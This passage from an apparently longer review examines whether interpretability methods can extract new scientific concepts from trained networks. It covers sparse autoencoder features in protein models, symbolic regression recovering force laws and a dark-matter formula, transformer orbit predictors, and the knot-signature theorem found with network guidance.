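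### Two sets of concepts for the same activations

A more basic objection is that the activations may not determine a unique set of concepts. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a small example in which a network has only two possible activations, u and v, each occurring half the time. The table shows two explanations of these activations. Its last two columns give the probability that each concept produces u or v.

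| Explanation | Concept | How often it occurs | Produces u | Produces v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| First | b | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | c | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | d | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

In the first explanation, v occurs with probability 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, as in the second. The two fit the data equally well, and more data would not help us choose between them. But an activation means something different under each. When the network produces v, concept d is certainly present under the second explanation, while a and b are equally likely under the first.

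We can exclude this example by assuming that a concept always produces the same activation and that different concepts produce different ones, but that isn't enough in general. If two concepts vary independently and both follow bell curves of the same width, a plot of the activations is a round cloud, and any two perpendicular directions describe it equally well. If usually only one of the concepts is active, the points form a cross whose arms lie along the right directions. SAEs rely on this sparsity. Squires and Ravikumar show how to derive conditions under which concepts are unique apart from their names, but nobody knows whether the activations of protein models meet those conditions.

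The problem also appears in practice. Squires and Ravikumar cite studies in which the same SAE, trained on the same data from different random starting points, learned very different features. An obvious response is to keep only features that recur. Claye and colleagues trained SAEs on two collections of immune cells and paired up the most similar concepts. The pairs matched better for scVI than for scGPT, perhaps because scGPT's inputs from the two collections had only 250 genes in common. Some pairs clearly had the same meaning. In one of these, the two concepts shared none of their ten most important genes, but the genes came from the same family.

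Recurrence is a useful filter, but a method can produce the same error twice. This ambiguity matters less for a matched feature, because the database is separate evidence that the concept is real. The SAE is the only evidence for an unmatched feature, so the objection is strongest for the features that might be new.

### A method that prefers known biology

Matching features to annotations favors what biologists already know, which seems unavoidable in a test that needs correct answers. In InterPLM, however, this preference also affected which features could be examined, because Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs for each layer and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot concepts. They would have rejected an SAE that captured less of the known biology and more of the unknown. Matching annotations is a reasonable way to check that an SAE works, but it is poorly suited to choosing one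 for discovery. They could have used a measure that needs no annotations, such as how well features recur across the 20 SAEs.

In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues go further in the same direction. They argue that a single SAE unit often mixes several concepts, so they use biological meaning to guide the SAE's training and separate them. This should make the features easier to name. But the more the known concepts shape the features, the less we can infer from a match about what the model learned by itself.

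### Use by the model and tests in the laboratory

Most of this evidence concerns whether concepts are present in the models. In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues point out that SAE features in protein models correlate with known concepts, and they set out to show how such features drive a model's predictions of which amino acids touch. They conclude, as in the title, that motifs gate the model's recognition of a domain, and that this recognition drives the predicted contacts.

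Simon and Zou tested whether ESM-2 uses its features on a simpler pattern. In collagen, the protein that gives skin and tendons their strength, every third amino acid is a glycine. Three of the features they found respond to this repeat. They strengthened these features on one glycine and hid the amino acid three places further along. ESM-2 then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden place, although nothing there had changed. When they strengthened features that respond to glycine in general, only the prediction at the altered position changed. So the model uses the repeat features to continue the pattern. The test worked because collagen's repeat was already known. Unnamed features pose the same problem here as in chess, since nobody knows what effect to predict.

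Experiments on real proteins could get around this problem, because their measurements don't depend on knowing what a feature means. In deep mutational scanning, biologists make thousands of variants of a protein, usually with one amino acid changed in each, and measure how well each variant works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared such measurements with SAE features for known concepts, such as the binding site for ATP, which supplies cells with energy. The protein lost more function in the experiments when a mutation silenced one of these features at more positions. The SAEs weren't trained on the measurements, so this is independent evidence that the features track something that matters to the protein's function.

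The study's result is weaker evidence for any particular feature label. ESM-2 is already good at predicting which mutations are harmful, and a harmful mutation may disturb many features at once, including irrelevant ones. A comparison with random directions in the activations would show how much the chosen features add. The features in this study had names from the start, so the experiments support known biology.

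Researchers could use the same data to look for unnamed features that predict a loss of function even among equally conserved positions. To test the best of these, a laboratory could change the amino acid that the feature picks out in one set of proteins, and change an equally conserved neighbour that it doesn't pick out in another set. If only the first change stopped the proteins from working, the feature would have led biologists to an important part of the protein that no annotation mentions. Neither Simon and Zou nor Claye and colleagues took an unnamed feature this far. Even after a positive result, biologists would have to work out what that part of the protein does before they could recognise the idea in a new protein.

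## Physics models and the search for laws inside them

Unnamed protein features are hard to test because nobody knows what they should do. A formula is much easier to test, even if the law it expresses has no name. A physicist who finds F = m₁m₂/r² inside a network can calculate the force it predicts for any two masses at any distance and compare that with measurements. A formula is therefore close to legible once someone has written it down, but extracting it from a network's many thousands of weights is hard.

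### Searching for a formula

Ordinary regression starts with a formula, such as y = ax + b, and fits the constants a and b. Symbolic regression also searches for the form of the formula. The user chooses building blocks, such as addition, multiplication and the exponential function, and a program combines them with the input quantities and constants. Many programs use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of formulas, makes random changes (such as replacing a plus sign with a multiplication sign), and favours those that are accurate and short.

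The number of possible formulas grows extremely fast with their length, so the search works only for small problems. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) divide larger problems by training a neural network made of separate parts, then fitting a formula to each part. If the answer combines two unknown functions, and finding each would take a billion attempts, searching for both together could take a billion times a billion attempts, while searching for them separately takes only two billion.

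Eureqa, a symbolic regression program, returned a meaningless formula that fitted badly when it was run directly on data from six bodies attracting one another.

### Messages between bodies

Cranmer and colleagues used a graph network, which treats every body as a node and connects the nodes with edges. One small neural network, φ, takes the properties of two bodies and produces a list of numbers called a message. Each body adds up the messages it receives. A second small network, ψ, turns that sum and the body's own properties into an acceleration:

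message from body j to body i: eᵢⱼ = φ(body i, body j)

acceleration of body i: aᵢ = ψ(body i, sum of all eᵢⱼ)

This layout resembles Newtonian mechanics, where the sum of the forces on a body determines its acceleration. But the messages don't have to be forces. Each can contain 100 numbers, and the network can spread information across those numbers in any way that gives good predictions.

The team therefore restricted the messages. One method is an L1 penalty, which pushes unnecessary entries towards zero. A simpler method, the bottleneck, limits each message to as many entries as the simulation has dimensions (two or three).

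There is a mathematical reason to expect short messages to be forces. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours. Two neighbours together cause the sum of the accelerations that each would cause alone, so

ψ(e₁ + e₂) = ψ(e₁) + ψ(e₂)

This makes ψ a linear function of the messages. If ψ can also be reversed, and the messages have no more entries than the acceleration, the messages must be the true forces up to a linear change, such as a rotation or a stretch.

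### A two-body force

Suppose body A is at (0, 0) and body B, with a mass of 10, is at (3, 4), so the distance between them is 5. In units where the gravitational constant is 1, A accelerates towards B by

10 × (3, 4) / 5³ = (0.24, 0.32)

A's own mass cancels because gravity pulls more strongly on a heavier body, but that body is also harder to move. The formula divides by r³ because it also multiplies by the displacement (3, 4), whose length is r, so the result still follows the usual inverse-square law.

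The network's message may mix the two directions. Its first entry could be 2 × 0.24 − 0.32 = 0.16. If a researcher records this entry for thousands of pairs of bodies, along with their masses and displacements, symbolic regression should find m(2Δx − Δy)/r³, where m is the mass of the other body. For this pair, the formula gives 10 × (6 − 4)/125 = 0.16. Another training run could produce coefficients other than 2 and −1, but the mass and the power of the distance are part of the law.

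The table shows the formulas the search returned for a two-dimensional simulation with an inverse-square force. Complexity is roughly the number of symbols in a formula. To balance accuracy against length, the team chose the formula with the largest gain, which is the drop in log error per added unit of complexity. I calculated the gains from the published errors.

| Formula for the message entry | Complexity | Average error | Gain |
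|---|---|---|---|
| −184Δy / r² | 8 | 913.8 | 0.25 |
| −142mΔy / r³ | 12 | 160.3 | 0.44 |
| (2.78 − 152mΔy) / r³ | 14 | 131.4 | 0.10 |
| (31.6Δx − 152mΔy) / r³ | 16 | 69.4 | 0.32 |
| (3.61 + 20.9Δx − 154mΔy) / r³ | 18 | 42.3 | 0.25 |
| (6.07 + 19.9mΔx − 154mΔy) / r³ | 20 | 18.4 | 0.42 |
| 0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3mΔx − 153mΔy) / r³ | 22 | 18.0 | 0.01 |

The rule narrowly prefers the formula with complexity 12. This formula depends correctly on mass and distance, but it leaves out Δx, and its error is almost nine times that of the formula with complexity 20. Someone who already knows the law will see that the longer formula is a more complete version of it, but anyone looking for an unknown law would need to study the whole list instead of trusting the rule.

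### Equal accuracy, unequal legibility

The team repeated the search with four kinds of force in two and three dimensions. The last column shows the prediction error for the inverse-square force in two dimensions.

| Restriction on the messages | Force laws recovered | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 | 1.6 |
| Bottleneck | 8 of 8 | 1.6 |
| L1 penalty | 6 of 8 | 1.2 |
| Penalty for departing from a standard bell curve | 4 of 8 | 9.3 |

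The unrestricted network predicted this force as well as the bottleneck network did, but symbolic regression recovered none of the force laws from it. Its messages may still have contained the forces, spread over many entries. In one simulation, symbolic regression returned a formula whose value jumped when the other body moved from below to above. So a network's prediction accuracy is a very weak indicator of whether anyone can read a law from it.

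The L1 version failed on electric charges in both two and three dimensions. The team also built a network that adds up energies instead of forces, and recovered from it the correct energy for two charges, proportional to q₁q₂/r.

One advantage of graph networks is that researchers can be fairly confident that the network uses what they find in its messages, because messages are the only way one body can affect another's predicted motion. A probe on an ordinary layer may detect information that the network doesn't use.

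### A new formula for dark matter

These simulations used known forces, so Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem without a known answer. Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe and collects in clumps called halos. Using a simulation with 215,854 halos, they trained a graph network to predict each halo's overdensity δ, the fraction by which the density there exceeds the average, so a δ of 1 means twice the average density. Only one of the 100 message entries carried information, so they had only one message function to fit.

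They compared the result with a formula they had designed by hand:

δ = C₁ + (C₂ + C₃M) × (total mass of other halos within 20 units)

Here M is the halo's own mass, the C's are fitted constants, and a unit is about 3 million light years. The new formula is

δ = C₁ + S / (C₂ + C₃M)

S = sum over neighbours of (C₄ + mass) / (C₅ + (C₆ × distance)^C₇)

| Formula | Average error in δ |
|---|---|
| The same constant for every halo | 0.421 |
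| Designed by hand | 0.121 |
| New, using speeds instead of masses | 0.120 |
| New, using masses | 0.0882 |

The new formula reduces the error by 27%. The version without masses uses the neighbours' relative speeds, which tend to be higher near massive halos. This version could be useful because astronomers can observe speeds more directly than masses.

Part of the improvement may come simply from fitting the cut-off radius. The fitted value of C₇ is 20.3, so a neighbour's weight changes very abruptly with distance. At some distance the weight falls to half. A neighbour 20% closer than that has about 99% of the full weight, and one 20% further away has about 2%. This is nearly a sharp cut-off, like the one in the hand-designed formula, except that its radius is fitted. The new formula also has seven constants, compared with three in the old one. Fitting the radius in the hand-designed formula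 too would make the comparison fairer.

The more interesting difference is in the effect of a halo's own mass. With the published constants and the same neighbours, a heavier halo has a higher predicted density in the old formula and a lower one in the new formula. This is easy to see from the formulas but would be hard to find in the network's weights. Cranmer and colleagues left a detailed interpretation for a later study.

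They also tested whether the formula works beyond the data used to find it. They removed the densest 20% of halos, trained a new network on the rest, and recovered a formula of the same form. On the removed halos, the network's average error rose from 0.063 to 0.142, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. This is good evidence that the formula captures something more general than the network's fit, although it comes from one simulation and one split of the data.

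Cranmer and colleagues say the form of the formula is new, though it reflects a known relationship between halos' masses and their surroundings. Astronomers can read the formula and apply it to new halos. But nobody yet knows when it should fail, because the team fitted it to data and did not derive it. By contrast, mathematicians proved the relation between knot invariants that another network helped them find.

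### Rediscovering gravity in the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the same approach to the solar system. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from NASA's HORIZONS system. The data covered 1980 to 2013 at 30-minute intervals, and the team used the first 30 years for training.

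They did not tell the network any body's mass. Each body instead had one adjustable number, which training fitted along with the network's weights, with the Sun's number fixed at 1. Symbolic regression on the trained interaction function then tested over 100 million formulas, and the best had the form of Newton's law of gravitation:

F = −G M₁M₂ r⃗ / r³

The 30 fitted numbers matched the masses relative to the Sun's, with an average error of about 9.1%. When the team replaced the network's interaction function with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula with these masses predicted the orbits about as well as Newtonian gravity with the true masses. It also did better than the network it came from, whose predicted orbits drifted from the real ones after several months.

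The remaining errors in the estimated masses also make physical sense. A body's own mass cancels out of its gravitational acceleration, so it can be inferred only from the body's effect on others. The estimates were poor for Venus and Mercury, which have no moons.

This is impressive, but Lemos and colleagues emphasise that it depended on prior knowledge of physics:

| Assumption | How they built it in |
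|---|---|
| Bodies interact in pairs, and the effects add up | One interaction for each of the 465 pairs |
| Only relative positions matter | The input contains displacements, not positions |
| No direction in space is special | Training rotates the data at random |
| Forces are equal and opposite (Newton's third law) | The second body in a pair receives the first body's interaction with its sign reversed |
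| Force equals mass times acceleration (Newton's second law) | The network divides the total interaction by the body's adjustable number |

What remained was to find how the force depends on the two masses and the distance. Even here, the choice of units helped. The network received the logarithms of distances and masses, and produced the logarithm of the force's strength. In these units, Newton's law is just a weighted sum:

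log F = log G + log M₁ + log M₂ − 2 log r

This is about as easy a function as a network could learn. The team chose logarithms because the distances and forces vary enormously, but a force with a less convenient form might have been much harder to recover.

In addition, the "observed" positions were calculated. They came from HORIZONS, which provides an ephemeris, a table of positions that astronomers produce by fitting a model of gravity to observations. The data therefore already followed the law that the team was looking for. The study still shows that the method can recover a law from precise orbits when the masses are unknown, but it doesn't show that the method would work with the patchy measurements available to early astronomers.

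### Nuclear physics concepts

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) looked inside models trained to reproduce nuclear data. They argue that large networks can learn simple, low-dimensional representations of their data, and that these can be useful for more than prediction. They extracted nuclear physics concepts from the models and found them "surprisingly faithful to human-derived domain knowledge".

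Kitouni and colleagues take this as a sign that interpretability could help people derive new understanding from trained models. The result supports the idea that these networks learn something physicists would recognise, but it doesn't show that anyone could spot a new concept in them. The researchers also mention earlier work in which models trained on simple arithmetic used different algorithms depending on the training setup. If scientific models vary in the same way, a concept found in one network may be missing from another.

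### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a more general network learns Newtonian mechanics without having it built in. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star, and it predicted positions with an r² above 0.9999.

That number is less impressive than it looks, because planets move only a little between observations. Repeating a planet's last position already gives an r² of about 0.998, calculated from the published errors with the average position in its orbit as the baseline. Still, the transformer does predict orbits well, with a squared error about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

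Vafa and colleagues then tested what the model had learned by training it further on small new tasks. Newtonian mechanics describes each moment of an orbit by a state, consisting of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that relies on this state should give similar answers for similar states, whatever new quantity it has to predict. The team created 100 small datasets, each with a different simple function of the state to predict. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each dataset and compared its predictions with those of an "oracle" that received the true state. The model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

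They also fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational forces. In the first test, it received the true force at 1% of the points in the orbits of the solar system's planets, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. In the second, it learned the strength of the force from thousands of simulated systems. The team fitted formulas to its predictions for five samples, which they call galaxies, and got five different laws:

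| Sample | Fitted law for the strength of the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the oracle's predictions, so the search could find the law when the predictions followed it. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample instead of learning one universal law.

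### How much the test shows

The test shows that a model can predict orbits accurately without being able to apply the physics behind them to a new task. The stronger conclusion about different laws is less convincing, because the five formulas look more like failed fits than laws that the model follows. All five describe the predictions of one fine-tuned model, and three of them don't include the distance. The formula cos(cos(2.19m₁)) stays between 0.54 and 1, whereas the true force varies nearly 20,000-fold with distance alone across the range of orbits in the simulation.

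The model may also have lacked information that the oracle had. The strength of the force depends on the planets' masses, but the orbits contain almost no information about those masses, because a small planet's mass hardly affects its orbit and the simulation ignored the pull between planets. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the training data. They also tried systems with two bodies of similar mass, where each visibly moves the other, and the model still failed.

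The first force test avoids the problem because the team scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. The model only had to learn that the force points towards the Sun and weakens with the square of the distance. Its failure on this test is the most convincing evidence that it had no readily usable concept of gravitational force.

However, a poor result on such tests doesn't show that the relevant information is missing. Vafa and colleagues also ran their state test on Othello, and a transformer trained on the game scored no better overall than an untrained one. Yet edits to Othello-GPT show that such a network can use an internal board. The trained transformer also did much better than a network without the earlier training when both were trained further on new tasks that depend on the board. For example, it judged which colour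 had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the other network.

### Kepler's description or Newton's

The most direct reply is *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), which examines why the transformer failed. One problem was how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, random at the start of training, so neighbouring bins began as unrelated as distant ones. When Liu and colleagues probed the trained model for the coordinate each bin represented, r² was only about 0.86. A model that represents positions this imprecisely will have difficulty calculating distances, and therefore a force that depends on them.

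Liu and colleagues gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. When Vafa and colleagues tried this, it worked less well, but Liu and colleagues found that adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed the problem. Without the noise, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away.

They then varied how many past positions the transformer could see and used linear probes to look for two descriptions of the orbit. Kepler's description treats the orbit as an ellipse with a certain size and shape. Newton's uses the force at each moment.

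| Past positions visible | r² for the force | r² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, a model can fit an ellipse and continue along it. With two, it has to work out how the planet's path bends:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed, so the acceleration is almost the only thing left to learn. This makes the near-perfect score for the force less surprising. As with the graph networks, the researchers set up the problem so that the model mainly had to learn the force. The simulation also had a single fixed sun of constant mass, so the model could learn how the force depends on distance but not how it depends on mass.

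The transformers that were given more positions made better predictions, even though they represented the force less precisely. Liu and colleagues suggest that an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So choosing the most accurate model would have meant choosing Kepler's description over Newton's. Kepler's description still counts as understanding in one sense, because ellipses are a correct human concept and are enough to predict these orbits, but they are much less useful for calculating how a comet moves when it passes close to Jupiter.

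These results weaken the case that transformers can't learn Newtonian forces, but they don't show that Vafa and colleagues' original model had learned Kepler's description. They also come only from probes, with no interventions to test whether the models use the force or the ellipse. A comparison with untrained networks would help, since some of the r² of about 0.9 could arise because the other quantities are easy to compute from positions. Because probes can only test for known quantities, Liu and colleagues suggest adding symbolic regression to search for simple laws automatically.

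### A law outside the chosen symbols

Symbolic regression also limits what people can find, because someone has to choose the symbols. As *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) explains, some methods only fit the coefficients of a fixed list of terms, so they can't discover any others. Methods that build formulas are more flexible, but they can still use only the operations they are given.

Cranmer and colleagues recovered a force that switches off at short distances because the symbols they allowed in their equations included "if" and "greater than". Lemos and colleagues allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which were enough to express the law of gravity but could not have expressed such a switch exactly.

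A search that lacks a needed symbol can still return a readable formula that fits the available data but is wrong. Suppose a force contains the factor e^(−r), but the search can only use those four operations. It might return 1/(1 + r + r²/2) instead. At r = 1, this gives 0.40, close to the correct value of 0.37. At r = 5, it gives 0.054, about eight times the correct value of 0.0067. Someone with data only from short distances could mistake the formula for the correct one.

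One warning sign would be an error that keeps falling as the formulas get longer, instead of levelling off, as it should once the right form appears. A better check would be to test the formula outside the original range, as Cranmer and colleagues did with the densest halos. If no formula works but a message depends on only one or two quantities, physicists can still plot it and add a new function to the list of symbols if the curve suggests one.

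The structure of the network is harder to correct this way. In the solar system study, the network had to infer the masses, but the researchers had already decided that each body would have exactly one such number and that bodies interact in pairs. If a real force depended on three bodies at once, the network could only approximate it with pairs, and no choice of symbols would recover the missing part.

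## Knot theory, from a trained predictor to a proved theorem

A theorem holds for every case it covers, unlike a formula fitted to simulated halos. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes how a trained network helped mathematicians find a relation between two kinds of knot measurement, which they then proved.

### Two ways to measure a knot

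A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled piece of string with its ends glued together. Two tangles are the same knot if you can turn one into the other without cutting the string. This is often hard to see, so mathematicians calculate invariants, quantities that stay the same however you pull the string. If two tangles have different values of an invariant, they are different knots.

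The signature, written σ, is an algebraic invariant. To calculate it, one takes a two-sided surface whose edge is the knot and records in a symmetric matrix how loops on the surface wind around each other. The signature is the number of positive eigenvalues of this matrix minus the number of negative ones, and for a knot it is always even. For the trefoil, the simplest nontrivial knot, one such matrix has the rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2). Its eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so σ = −2.

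Geometric invariants describe the space around the knot. For most knots, though not the trefoil, this space has exactly one hyperbolic geometry, meaning one with constant negative curvature, so its volume is an invariant. The two families come from quite different branches of mathematics, and few results connected them.

### Predicting the signature

The mathematicians suspected that the geometric invariants contain information about the algebraic ones. They chose the signature as the target because it is well understood, easy to calculate even for large knots, and a whole number. The team used conventional software to calculate invariants for about 1.7 million knots that can be drawn with at most 16 crossings and about a million random knots drawn with 80 crossings.

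The network had three hidden layers of 300 units and predicted a knot's signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. On knots it had not seen, it was right 78% of the time, compared with a chance baseline of 25%. Every wrong prediction was off by 2, the gap between neighbouring signature values.

This was strong evidence of a relation, but a failure would have been only weak evidence against one. In *On the Learnability of Knot Invariants* (2025), no network learned the Arf invariant, which is always 0 or 1, even from descriptions that fully determine the knot. In *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023), Williamson, who co-wrote the *Nature* study, describes similar trouble with parity, where changing any one input reverses the answer.

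### Which inputs mattered

To see what the network relied on, the team used gradient saliency, an attribution method that scores each input xᵢ by

rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Here L is the network's prediction error, and the derivative measures how fast L changes when only xᵢ changes. If raising an input by 0.01 raises L by 0.03 for one knot and lowers it by 0.01 for another, the derivatives are about 3 and −1, and the input's score over these two knots is 2. The team rescaled the inputs first because the scores would otherwise depend on the units.

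The three inputs with high scores were the longitudinal translation λ and the real and imaginary parts, a and b, of the meridional translation μ = a + bi. All three describe the cusp, the part of the space nearest the knot, where the space narrows into an infinitely long tube. The tube's cross-section is the surface of a doughnut, which becomes a parallelogram when cut open and flattened. One side of the parallelogram corresponds to the meridian, a loop around the string, and the other to the longitude, a loop along it. The longitudinal translation is the length of the longitude side. The meridional translation is a complex number that gives the length of the meridian side and its direction relative to the longitude side.

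The team then trained a new network on these three numbers alone, and it did about as well as the original. This check was important because saliency is unreliable by itself, and Williamson notes that it is apparently "very brittle in real-world applications".

*KAN* (2024) later repeated the task with a new kind of network, whose parts are simple curves that one can plot, and the results show some of this brittleness. This network depended mostly on a, whereas DeepMind's attribution, according to the paper, had put b first. Used alone, a gave 65.0% accuracy and b only 43.8%. Both networks singled out the same three inputs, but the order of those inputs was not reliable.

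*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) slightly overstates the case in calling the retraining decisive evidence that almost all information about the signature lies in the cusp. In the KAN experiments, accuracy fell from 81.6% with 17 inputs to 78.2% with three, and a network's accuracy only shows how much information that network could extract.

### From three numbers to a natural slope

Attribution identified the inputs but gave no formula. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

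slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λa / (a² + b²)

K is the knot, and Re means the real part of a complex number. For example, if λ = 10 and μ = 0.5 + i, the slope is 10 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 4.

The slope also has a geometric meaning. If you start on the meridian and walk across the doughnut's surface at right angles to it until you meet it again, you will have gone once along the longitude and back by a number of meridians equal to the slope. In the example, the walk is λ − 4μ = 8 − 4i, which is at right angles to μ because 8 × 0.5 − 4 × 1 = 0.

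When the team plotted the signature against the slope, the points lay close to a straight line, with the signature about half the slope. The knot in the example should therefore have a signature of about 2. A linear model using only the slope was right 78% of the time, as often as the original network with all its inputs.

### A conjecture that fitted the data and was false

The mathematicians first guessed that the gap between twice the signature and the slope is limited by the volume:

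|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

Here vol(K) is the hyperbolic volume of the space around the knot, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that have to work for every hyperbolic knot. Several large datasets supported this conjecture. To try to disprove it, the team then built about 36,000 knots by twisting strands into braids and joining their ends, and found counterexamples.

The companion paper, *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021), shows why the conjecture fails. In one family of knots, q is the number of full twists added to one part of the knot. The slope is about −9q and twice the signature is about −8q, so the gap between them grows roughly like q, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. A large enough q therefore violates the inequality, whatever its constants. Small knots and random ones presumably seldom contain so many twists in one place, so the first datasets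 did not reveal the failure.

The corrected version is a theorem. There is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) / inj(K)³

The new term, inj(K), is the injectivity radius, roughly the largest radius at which a ball placed anywhere outside the cusp does not overlap itself. Heavy twisting creates a very short loop in the space around the knot, which makes inj(K) small and the right-hand side large. The companion paper also proves a refined version in which the bound depends only on the volume, but the slope includes corrections for certain short loops.

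To fit the data, c must be at least 0.23392, and Davies and colleagues think it reasonable to conjecture that 0.3 is enough. With c = 0.3, the bound for a knot with volume 10 and injectivity radius 0.5 is 0.3 × 10 / 0.125 = 24, so its signature is within 12 of half the slope. This bound is far looser than the pattern in the data, where half the slope usually identifies the exact signature. But that pattern has only been observed for knots in the datasets, and the theorem also covers infinitely many knots that nobody has measured.

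### Dividing the credit

| Contributor | What it supplied |
|---|---|
| Conventional software | The invariants of every knot in the datasets |
| Trained network | Evidence that the geometric invariants predict the signature |
| Attribution | The three inputs to concentrate on |
| Mathematicians | The initial suspicion, the choice of invariants, the natural slope, both conjectures, the counterexamples and the proof |

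Some accounts overstate the machine's role. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) calls the theorem perhaps the most impressive result of machine learning in knot theory, and states that a saliency map determined all four of the theorem's invariants. But the team chose the signature in advance, and the slope was not among the network's original inputs. Saliency may have helped with the correction, since the injectivity radius was among the next most salient inputs, though the heavily twisted knots point to that radius even without saliency.

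Nobody examined the network's hidden layers either. Gradient saliency measures how the prediction error changes with the inputs, not what the hidden layers compute, so there is no direct evidence that the network computed anything like the natural slope. A linear probe on the hidden layers could test this. A probe on the raw inputs would be a useful baseline, because the slope is not a weighted sum of λ, a and b. The case therefore shows that people can get a new concept from studying a network, but not that the network already represented it.

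### Would ordinary statistics have been enough?

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, a review of the *Nature* study, Ernest Davis (2021) argues that deep learning played a small role in the knot result. (He is not the Alex Davies who led the study.) He divides the project into eleven steps and finds machine learning in only two: the observation that the network predicts the signature, and the reduction to three inputs. Deep learning is most useful when there are very many inputs and no small group of them matters much. The knot problem had twelve inputs, three of which mattered, and nearly three million examples. Davis thinks conventional statistics or a support vector machine, an older machine learning method, would have been more suitable.

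Later evidence mostly supports Davis. The companion paper mentions that initial scatter plots showed a correlation between the signature and the real part of μ. The KAN paper reports an unpublished finding from Georgia Tech that an ordinary network with 60 parameters reaches 80% accuracy. The original network had about 200,000 parameters, by Davis's count.

Checking each input separately for a linear correlation with the signature could still have missed part of the answer. A knot's mirror image has the opposite signature and the opposite a, but the same λ and b. In a dataset with equal numbers of knots and mirror images, λ and b would therefore have no linear correlation with the signature, although the slope depends on both, and the check would have found only a. A method that lets inputs interact should find all three, and many such methods existed before deep learning.

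Davies and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. They accept that traditional methods can rediscover simple relations, but argue that these methods become less useful or infeasible when the inputs are numerous or complex, or when the relation is strongly nonlinear. This is a good defence of their general approach, but it does not show that the knot problem needed a neural network.

Their second result, a better example, concerns permutations, which are rearrangements of a list. Each suitable pair of permutations has a graph and a short polynomial. The graphs in the team's data had up to 362,880 nodes. Mathematicians conjectured about 40 years ago that the graph alone determines the polynomial. The team trained a network to predict the polynomial's coefficients from the graph, then used saliency to find the nodes that most influenced its predictions. Edges of one type, called extremal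 reflections, were unexpectedly common among these nodes. This led the mathematicians to find a way to split the graph into two parts from which they could calculate the polynomial.

Davis agrees that his point about statistics does not apply here, because the graphs are enormous and their relation to the polynomials is complex. However, the proof covered only one way of splitting each graph, and someone given only the unlabelled graph would not know which split to use. The team conjectured that every split of this kind works, which would settle the old conjecture. They checked about 3 million graphs without finding an exception, but the first knot conjecture had also fitted large datasets.

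### What made a proof possible

The mathematicians' proof establishes the inequality regardless of how well the network was trained or whether saliency ranked its inputs correctly. The proof would be just as valid if the idea had come from a scatter plot. The unnamed protein features and AlphaZero's new chess concepts have no comparable support.

Several features of the problem helped. Every input was a quantity that knot theorists already understood, so they knew where to look once the method had picked out three. The same method applied to AlphaZero would return a list of squares and pieces. The invariants also have exact definitions, and the team could build new knots to try to refute a particular guess. In biology, even a successful experiment would not establish a rule for every protein.

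A formula also has to mean something before anyone can prove much about it. The KAN authors searched automatically for formulas that predict the signature, and one of the results was

4.76λa / (3.09b + 6.05a² + 3.54b²)

The formula was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 83.1% for the natural slope on the same data. It resembles the slope, but its coefficients have no geometric meaning that would suggest a proof. The researchers also knew the answer they were trying to recover, and came this close only by assuming that the formula was a ratio of two polynomials.

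The natural slope meets the standard for a legible idea because a mathematician can calculate it for any hyperbolic knot, and the theorem states exactly where the relation holds. It also has uses beyond predicting signatures, such as in the study of Dehn surgery, which removes a tube around a knot and glues it back differently to make a new three-dimensional space. The theorem implies that the signature limits which of these surgeries can produce a non-hyperbolic space.

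Training a network on mathematical data does not guarantee such successes. The KAN paper also searched the knot data for relations among all 18 invariants without choosing a target. This search rediscovered the link to the signature and found two other relations that mathematicians already knew. The paper acknowledges that it had "not discovered anything new yet". Williamson calls the step from a trained network to human understanding "notoriously difficult", and in the permutation project, turning the salient graphs into a conjecture took considerable work.

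## Medical models and signals that clinicians did not know

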